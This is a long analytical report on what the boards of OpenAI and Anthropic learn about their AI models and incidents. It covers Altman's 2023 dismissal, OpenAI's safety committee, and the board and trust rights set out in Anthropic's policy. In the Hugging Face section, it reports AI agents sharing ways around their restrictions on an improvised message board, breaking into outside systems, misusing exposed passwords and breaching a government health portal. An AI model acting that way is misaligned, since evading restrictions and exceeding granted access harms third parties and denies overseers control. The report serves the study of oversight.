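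According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. The four directors signed the dismissal on November 16.

The memo was a poor basis for such an important decision. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever testified that he had fully believed what she told him. He repeated claims about how Altman had left an earlier job at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, without checking them with the colleague who had told Murati. The memo suggested people the directors might interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them and did not remember discussing it with the other directors. When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

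Sutskever was not a neutral investigator either. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. In hindsight he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

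Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman but described them as "completely management related". Khaleej Times reports that she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they dismissed him. According to Field, she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return.

It is fair to say that, in relying on the memo, the directors made the mistake they accused Altman of making and acted on information that nobody had verified. But only one of the five episodes, GPT-4 Turbo, depended on the memo. The outside directors had experienced the ChatGPT launch themselves. On Hagey's account, they had also learned of the missing approvals, the Indian test and the ownership of the fund by other means. They would have had reasons to doubt what Altman told them even if the whole memo had been wrong.

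### The WilmerHale review and Altman's answer

After Altman returned, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed members of the former board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not a full report. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It did not find that the board dismissed him because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

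The review found that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not make it necessary. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's testimony eighteen months later supports this criticism. He also said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

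OpenAI's supporters can fairly cite the review against the rumour that the directors had panicked over a dangerous new model. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner also rejected that rumour. But a loss of trust can itself concern safety. If a chief executive wrongly tells directors that a committee has approved a product, they have a reason to distrust him even if the product is harmless. The published summary did not examine the individual episodes or state whether Altman's statements had been accurate, so the factual disputes remain open.

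David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and falsely saying none was required, even if the model later proved safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion rested on facts Molo had asked him to assume. OpenAI's experts attacked his evidence, and one, the Harvard law professor John Coates, called parts of it flatly wrong. But the criticisms reported by Local News Matters concerned OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and its use of a for-profit subsidiary, not what a chief executive owes a board.

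Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He accepted that there had been a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." These answers are from KTVU's *Live updates*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he also called himself an honest businessperson.

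Altman's denial is hard to test because it is mainly about intent. An executive can leave a board badly informed without meaning to deceive it, by forgetting to mention things or assuming that directors would not care. Toner's account of how he responded to complaints fits either interpretation. She said that he always had an innocuous explanation for each incident, and that the directors stopped believing him only after years of such explanations.

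### What the verdict decided

On May 18, 2026, a jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The law gave him two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and he had filed in 2024. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not need to decide whose account of the facts was true. Musk claimed that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Altman's candour with directors was part of the evidence for those claims, but whether he had been honest with them would not by itself have decided the case. The verdict therefore does not clear him of the former directors' accusations or discredit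 their testimony.

In sworn testimony for the trial, Toner, McCauley and Murati all said Altman had been untruthful. Their testimony is better evidence than anonymous interviews because lying under oath risks prosecution for perjury, but all three had been in conflict with him and were recalling events from more than two years earlier.

### Where the information was lost

According to these accounts, managers or employees knew each of the facts that the outside directors lacked. The board never received some of these facts and received altered versions of others. The table assumes that the directors' account is correct, which Altman disputes, at least about his intentions.

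| Episode | Where the information was lost | What directors could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Managers knew of the plan but did not pass it up | A calendar of planned releases |
| GPT-4 features | Altman misreported the DSB's decisions to the board | The DSB's written approvals, which Toner requested |
| Test in India | People at OpenAI knew, but the board heard only by chance | Microsoft's live tests, compared with the DSB's approvals |
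| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman misreported legal advice to Murati, one level below the board | Kwon's own account, and the DSB's file on the model |
| Startup fund | Altman knew that he owned it but did not tell the board | The fund's legal papers, and a yearly declaration of interests |

None of the five was a failure to detect a problem. That may only be because a problem nobody noticed in 2022 would have had no witnesses in 2026. There are also hints that the directors might not have understood an accurate report. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, has said that a director he contacted had not tried the model and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards. Any director could have found this out by asking for access to the model and using it for an afternoon.

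Most of the other checks would have taken almost as little effort, but the directors needed to know there was something to check. Toner could ask for the three approvals because Altman had mentioned them, but nobody had mentioned the Indian test, so there was no claim to verify. A director had the right to inspect only the nonprofit's own records. Getting records from the business would have required a majority of the board, and until 2023 Sutskever thought most of the directors were on Altman's side.

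Asking questions is also risky when the chief executive is under suspicion. A director who asks the general counsel whether Altman has told the truth can expect Altman to hear about it. This risk helps explain why the directors worked in secret and did not interview the people named in the memo, but it does not excuse their failure to question anyone before dismissing him.

A routine report would have avoided this problem. If the DSB had sent the directors its decisions every month, with a list of every place where a model was in use, they could have found out about India without anyone making an accusation. They would have seen Bing on the list with no matching decision. The engineers who ran the systems would have had to provide that list, though, and Microsoft would have had to supply its share.

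## What has OpenAI's safety committee been told since the 2025 restructuring?

The directors who dismissed Altman had no routine way to find out which models had passed a safety review. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now reviews major models before release and has delayed several of them, but OpenAI has published little about what it tells the committee. Some employees noticed warning signs about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but there is no public evidence that anyone told the SSC about them.

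### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's dismissal and return as chief executive. The committee was weak at first. The board gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), and Altman was one of its four members, so he was helping to review his own company's safety decisions. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

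That September the SSC became an independent oversight body. Altman left it, Zico Kolter took over as chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns, as The Decoder reported.

OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, from the same month, is one of the few public descriptions of what the committee receives. According to the update, the SSC had reviewed the safety assessment of the newly released o1 model. It would continue to receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on how OpenAI monitored them after release. It would also meet regularly with people from the safety and security teams, and the full board would get periodic briefings.

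These reports are mainly about what models can do and how the public uses them, so the committee would not necessarily learn from them which employees or AI agents were using an unreleased model, or what those agents could access. "Regular" is also vague, since a quarterly report is regular but could still arrive ten weeks after an incident. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (February 2025) again described the SSC's role as overseeing major releases.

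### What the 2025 agreements entitle the committee to know

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured about 20 commitments from OpenAI and then agreed not to object to its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a very similar list. They matter a great deal to Kolter because he is not a director of the Group and so cannot use a director's right to inspect its records.

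Under paragraph 9, the SSC stays in the Foundation and keeps the powers the nonprofit's board gave it in a resolution of September 15, 2024. These include overseeing safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", so its authority covers models still in training. The Foundation and the Group also had to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.

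OpenAI had to send that contract to California's attorney general, but it has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain complained that the SSC's powers were either under-defined or defined in documents outsiders could not read. A year later the group was still asking, for example, whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon contract determines who can use the models, but managers might regard it as an ordinary sale.

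Another commitment, in paragraph 8, forbids the Group's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. This gives managers who want revenue to count a reason to describe a decision as commercial. The SSC might then never hear of the decision, in which case it could not challenge the description.

Paragraph 10 gives Kolter, the committee's chair, the right to attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. He also receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, and any further information they get about the safety and security of AI. This is generous for a board observer, but it covers only information that reaches the Group's board. If managers keep a failed test from the Group's directors, they can also keep it from Kolter without breaching paragraph 10.

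The wording leaves two smaller gaps:

- **What Altman knows:** Altman is a Group director, but what he learns as chief executive is presumably not "shared with the PBC Board" until someone puts it before the other directors.
- **One-off papers:** Kolter is entitled to papers outside the regular set only if they relate to safety and security. A single memo about giving a business partner early access to a model might not qualify, though he would hear about it if the directors discussed it at a meeting.

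Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Foundation must also notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. The power to halt a release helps the committee get information, because managers with a launch date have good reason to answer its questions quickly. They have less reason to hurry when a model is for internal use only.

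### A separate claim to models and staff

Paragraph 13 gives the nonprofit Foundation a way to learn things that the Group's board does not know. The Group must provide, free of charge, the resources and staff that the Foundation reasonably requires to support its mission, including advanced research, AI models and access to the Group's employees. If they cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

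The SSC could use this access to test an unreleased model, or to have a researcher repeat a test whose result looked too good. It could also talk to the engineers who run the sandboxes instead of relying on an executive's summary. This goes further than section 220(d), which gives a director access to documents but no power to question staff.

But the paragraph provides for services and resources, and does not mention incident reports or company records. Managers could argue that the Foundation needs models for its charitable work, not to investigate the Group. They could also invoke a condition that access to research must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property. The Foundation's board could overrule them, because its view of what the mission requires prevails. Delaware's announcement lists the same kinds of access but does not mention this rule for settling disputes.

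The greater weakness is that paragraph 13 does not require the Group to volunteer anything, so the committee has to ask. A committee that has not heard about a sandbox failure has no reason to request the engineers who dealt with it.

A dispute would also put most of the Foundation's directors in an awkward position, because they would have to overrule a company whose board they also sit on. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from November 2026, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom are also on the Group's board. Paragraph 14 required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its own board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

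Financial incentives might also discourage the Foundation from asking difficult questions. It will receive additional shares if the Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. There is no sign that this has happened, and the Foundation's existing stake gives it a large interest in the Group's success anyway.

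### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides on safeguards and can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and, under paragraph 11, can require more safeguards.

The committee needs to see both the advisory group's recommendations and what leadership did with them. Suppose the group recommends three safeguards for a new model and leadership accepts two. If the paper sent to the committee describes only the final plan, directors would see a model with two working safeguards. The plan might look reasonable, and nothing in the paper would prompt them to ask about the third safeguard. The people who rejected that safeguard may also write the paper.

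OpenAI's capability thresholds affect when the committee should get involved. The company's rules prohibit it from releasing a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI plans no release. The committee would have to follow such a model from training onwards to know whether OpenAI was following its own rules.

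In the summer of 2026, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had no up-to-date published standard to apply. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dated from April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework did not mention that OpenAI now had two boards, or that the SSC could require safeguards. OpenAI had intended to add rules for models with critical capabilities before it had such a model. But it concluded on August 7 that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and did not promise to revise the framework until August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

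OpenAI introduced new safeguards for Astra, including stricter isolation and more monitoring, and paused work that did not meet them. Not For Private Gain calls these measures improvised. They may still have been good, but a director could not compare them with anything OpenAI had promised in advance. The SSC had to judge for itself whether they were enough, using information from the people who designed them.

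OpenAI also has a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework, but Not For Private Gain points out that the newer framework applies largely to models deployed outside the company, while the older one also covers internal deployment. Directors told only that a model was "compliant" might not know which rules it had met.

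The staff behind these assessments have changed too. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. The two sides agree that separate leaders are responsible for different risks, such as cyber and biological ones, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*. According to OpenAI, these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

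Constantin argues that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Specialists may well understand their own subject better than a general team would, but some dangers involve more than one specialty, as when a model with strong hacking skills also learns to cheat on its tests. The SSC would then depend on Jain or the Safety Advisory Group to connect the two findings.

### What the committee has done

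Kolter described some of the SSC's work under oath on May 12, 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He testified that nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This sworn testimony, from the person best placed to know, is the best evidence that the SSC does more than approve what managers submit. The informal delays are especially useful evidence because they suggest that the committee reads its papers closely enough to notice what is missing, and that the papers often lack something it needs.

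Not For Private Gain notes that details of when and why the SSC used these powers are still missing. Kolter had chaired the committee for about 20 months when he testified, 13 of them before the restructuring, so some or all of the delays may predate the 2025 agreements. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

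Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the Group "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that insiders do not see the Foundation as an overseer.

That is a lot to infer from one answer. Taylor was answering a question about research, and the SSC does not need its own laboratory to supervise someone else's. But it is odd that Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit, left out its power to halt a release, which is its main way of controlling safety at OpenAI.

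Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money and run its operations, and it still had no chief executive that September. The SSC's members are part-time directors. Without staff, they have to compare reports and chase missing answers themselves, or ask the company to do it.

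The SSC may have help that OpenAI has not announced, since paragraph 13 would let it borrow the Group's employees. They would know the systems well, but they would be checking the work of their own managers, to whom they would later return.

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the Group to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, but it does not require the Foundation to request any staff. *OpenAI Report Card* therefore overstates the Foundation's obligations when it claims that the memorandum requires it to staff the SSC properly. If the committee has no staff because it never requested any, OpenAI may be complying fully with the agreement.

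### The Hugging Face incident

On the day Kolter testified, an OpenAI agent posted the first known message on the improvised board that agents later used to share ways around their restrictions. The table combines the timeline OpenAI published in August with dates from Not For Private Gain and CyberScoop.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents began leaving messages for one another | Apparently nobody; an internal team noticed in late May |
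| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | Responders, who advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 4 | Agent activity caused an internal service to fail | The security team, which opened an incident the next day |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after repairs | The incident's leaders, who did not know about the message board |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems | Nobody had yet connected the break-in with OpenAI's models |
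| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | Senior management and, by about this date, the SSC |

OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later timeline, the alert that prompted OpenAI's investigation came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, and the company made the connection on July 20.

The warnings did not reach even the people leading the response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the June alert also came from agents using the message board, so two groups of employees had apparently seen signs of a problem by July 5. Unaware of that problem, the incident's leaders treated the failed service as a security fault, repaired it and let the evaluations continue. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have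 been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain.

A report to the SSC on July 5 might therefore have been honest but of little use. It would probably have described an outage, the stolen passwords and the repairs. The committee would have learned that agents could damage OpenAI's systems, but not that the agents had been working together for weeks.

### When did the committee hear?

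OpenAI has not published when it first told the SSC about the incident or any of the events before it. The earliest public reference to briefings is in the July 21 disclosure, in which OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and on their impact, so the briefings had probably begun by then. OpenAI had linked its models to the break-in only the day before, so it seems to have told the SSC fairly quickly once it understood what had happened.

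The statement does not specify whether these briefings covered May and June. It refers to the new controls, which slowed research, but directors could discuss them at length without learning that responders had let an evaluation continue after an alert.

Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 28, OpenAI added that it would discuss the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete. Both statements could be true whether the committee chose the questions and saw the evidence as it came in, or managers investigated themselves and presented their conclusions at the end.

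After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18 its largest planned training run was still on hold. These were major decisions about the safety of model development, which should fall under the SSC's right of approval. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in its August 18 announcement, so outsiders also cannot tell whether the SSC demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

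The SSC may have known about the June alert and agreed that the evaluations could continue. That would be a failure of judgement by the committee, and reporting rules would not have prevented it. More likely, nobody told the committee. The responders did not think the alert was serious enough to stop one test, so they had little reason to report it to a board committee. The leaders of the July response did not know the full story, so they could not have reported it.

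### Why the committee's rights did not help

The SSC had no known right to receive the early warnings automatically. Kolter could see what the Group's board received, but there is no public evidence that anyone had told that board about the warnings. The Foundation could have asked to speak to the team that noticed the message board in May, but it would have needed to know there was something to ask about.

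The committee's questions before a release, which Kolter said often cause delays, did not help either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the break-in. OpenAI never intended to release the model, so the SSC had no final review in which to ask for more data and no launch to delay.

This is a serious gap, because a model under development can be more capable than any model on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had weakened the protections on the models in these tests to measure their full hacking ability. The SSC's formal authority covers development, but the best-documented point at which it receives information is just before a model's public release.

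OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Under the system it described in August, software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

If that rule had applied on June 27, the responders would have needed a firm reason to let the evaluation continue. The rule deals well with the immediate danger, since stopping a runaway agent shouldn't have to wait for a part-time director. But OpenAI's description does not cover when the SSC would hear about such an alert, or whether it would learn of alarms that staff had dismissed, such as the one on June 27.

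Outside investigators have not filled the gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes many of the key events in the attack but not the observation in May, the alert in June or the failure on July 4, when someone might have alerted the SSC in time.

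The investigators, too, focused mainly on how the models behaved. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this work as validating key findings and suggesting changes to technology, policies and procedures. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its detection and response. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessments that OpenAI began in November, which concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

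### The Medicare portal breach

A second incident raises the same question about the SSC. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

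The delay may have occurred because OpenAI did not discover what its agent had done until late summer, or because it knew earlier and waited to tell the government. Only waiting would clearly be a failure to pass on information. On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that it had found, during its review, a few cases of models using exposed passwords on other online services, and promised to notify the owners. It did not name the services, so it is unclear whether the Medicare portal was among them.

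No public record shows when the SSC heard about the Medicare breach. The breach should have been easier to recognise as important than the message board, because a director does not need to understand sandboxes to see why unauthorised access to a government health system matters. If OpenAI knew about the breach in July, it could have told the committee in the briefings it was already giving.

### The annual report

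The Group's annual report could clarify the SSC's role. Paragraph 17 of the California memorandum requires the Group to report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet published its first report. The restructuring's first anniversary fell in late October, and it is unclear whether the report has appeared since.

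Paragraph 17 only requires OpenAI to report progress on its mission, so the report need not mention the safety committee. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents, what the committee did in response, and when it has delayed models. It also calls for figures on the committee's staff and funding, so that outsiders can compare them from year to year. OpenAI could publish the dates of briefings without helping attackers, although some details of security incidents might help them.

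The attorneys general can learn more than the public. Under paragraph 18, California's office can meet senior people from the Group every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The paragraph does not mention the SSC, so these meetings may not include the directors who know most about safety.

California is also investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents. The committee's agendas, papers and minutes from May to July would probably be enough to show what it knew before the break-in.

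## What do Anthropic's directors and trustees learn about its models?

Anthropic's published rules are more specific than OpenAI's about what information its directors and trustees receive. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether to release a model, then send both groups the risk assessment behind the decision. The rules on incidents are much weaker. When a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website in July 2026, no published rule clearly required anyone to tell the board.

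### Who chooses the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes, so they can decide the other three seats alone, including one that investors used to fill. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee in July 2026. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

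In early October, as loops worked out, the trust had three directors on the board: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust had left its fourth seat, which would have given it a majority, empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors chose. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. With support from his sister and Razavi, Dario Amodei could therefore have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors.

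Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also chairs the board. Chairs usually shape the agenda, so an executive has a good deal of influence over what the other directors discuss. She also sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

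The board now has a safety and risk committee, which it lacked in 2025. Its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, do not work for Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy does not mention the committee and directs reports to the whole board, although the committee would be the natural place to send a worrying test result. The policy also gives the committee no power comparable to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release.

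According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by a writer on AI (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders can overrule the trust, but only with the employees' support. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of stock that has no economic value and carries votes only on certain matters. They lose it if they join a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). On Mowshowitz's reading, the trust would gain power if most of the founders left, because the founders' own special stock would eventually disappear.

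### Who approves a release?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December.

The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. It passes through three stages:

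1. Specialists inside Anthropic draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also make the final decision on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it.
3. They "promptly" send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

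Under the policy, two officers decide on ordinary releases, and the directors learn of the decision afterward. This supports Kevin Frazier's remark to Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring release decisions to go to the board.

The one exception involves what the policy calls "marginal risk analysis", the argument that releasing a risky model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trustees can therefore directly veto Anthropic's use of an argument that a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to make.

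The exception depends on who decides what counts as a "major role", which the policy does not specify. In practice it is probably the chief executive and the RSO, who also approve the report. They could describe competitors' models as background and rest their case on Anthropic's own safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, describes a lower bar, with approval required if the decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. Under version 3.4, partly relying on marginal risk only requires Anthropic to explain the comparison in the report.

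Anthropic also does not publish a Risk Report with each release. If it launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require anyone to send this analysis to the board first. A director could therefore learn about a new model's risks from Anthropic's website, much as Helen Toner learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

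The board could still stop a release by ordering Dario Amodei to wait. But the directors would have to know that a release was coming and have some reason to object, and the policy doesn't provide them with a calendar of planned launches.

### What reaches the board and the trust

Under the policy, only the trustees, not the directors, have a right to regular briefings. The directors must be told about breaches of the policy, but the trustees need not be.

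| Information | Board | LTBT | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, decisions and internal feedback | Receives | Receives | Promptly after the two officers approve the report |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve | Whenever Anthropic makes this argument |
| Briefings on training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risks | No stated right | Receives | "Regularly" |
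| Reports of possible breaches of the policy | Receives | No stated right | Quarterly |
| Confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk | Receives | No stated right | Promptly |
| Safety roadmap, with goals for improving safeguards | Receives | Receives | No set date |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve | Anthropic must consult it | Before they take effect |
| Incident that breaches no rule in the policy | No stated right | No stated right | No set date |

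These gaps may matter little, because the trust can ask the directors it elected what they have heard, and those directors can ask the trustees. The policy names the officers who must inform the board and the trust only in the case of Risk Reports. But the RSO is responsible for carrying out the whole policy, so would be accountable for briefings or quarterly updates that were late or lacked detail.

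The internal feedback is the most useful item in the table. At OpenAI, managers could send the SSC a final plan that omits a safeguard they rejected. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, should see what the report's internal critics thought of it. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so an executive would take a risk by giving the board a softened version. One of those employees would probably notice if the two versions were compared.

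Employees can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, a director must be among those who can receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports of breaches, including those that Anthropic did not substantiate, so managers cannot hide a complaint from the directors by dismissing it.

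Evaluation results can reach the board more slowly. The policy does not require anyone to tell the directors about an alarming result when it comes in. A Risk Report need not cover the 30 days before its publication, and the next report can follow six months later. A result that came in at the start of those 30 days could therefore take nearly seven months to reach the board in a Risk Report. The trustees might hear about it sooner in a briefing, depending on how often "regularly" means.

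Anthropic must publish an analysis of an unreleased model within 30 days of deciding that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. Staff may have been using the model for weeks before that decision.

The results may also understate what a model can do. An October 2024 review in the change log for Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts at a task. Anthropic considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. Its internal report had disclosed the problem, but a director who saw only the scores could not have spotted it.

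Length is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section of more than 65 pages on models acting against their developers' intentions. A company director reading at the speed Board Intelligence found typical would spend 20 to 26 minutes on that section alone. A busy director may read only the executive summary, which is about four pages long.

The August report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes that people missed. But Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems could come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be able to manipulate the evidence, and it recommends very high standards of proof in that case. The directors would need to know which parts of a report a model had written or checked.

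### What the trust can find out for itself

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could materially affect the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Before the share offering, these actions included the transfer of a majority of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. Loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again when it went public, so the list may have changed.

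The trustees' right to advance notice has a firmer legal basis than anything in the voluntary RSP, but it covers Anthropic's planned actions, not its findings. Anthropic would have to tell the trustees before handing a powerful model to another company, but this provision would not require it to tell them if a test showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The trust's other rights date only from April 2026, when Anthropic added regular briefings for the trustees to the RSP. The same revision let them request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. An outside review matters because Anthropic's managers control almost everything else the trustees receive. The reviewers see the report with very few redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

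Anthropic can change these rights more easily than it can change the certificate. The board approves amendments to the RSP and only has to consult the trust, so it could end the briefings even if the trustees objected. It is unlikely to do so while the trust can replace a majority of the directors.

The trust agreement, which governs the trust, might give the trustees further rights to information. It was private before the share offering. In early October, Loops urged Anthropic to publish it, and on October 22 Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque. On October 26, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, and Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among them. The agreement therefore appears to be public now, which weakens the complaint about secrecy.

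Bilanz also reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The RSP supports this claim only for Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. In other cases the trust would have to persuade or replace the directors it elects. Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment describes the trustees' role more modestly, as advising the board and management on critical decisions about risk.

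Even a complete set of legal documents would not show how well informed the trustees are. They might receive a frank two-hour briefing every month or a few slides every quarter, and either could count as "regular". The trust does comment publicly at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

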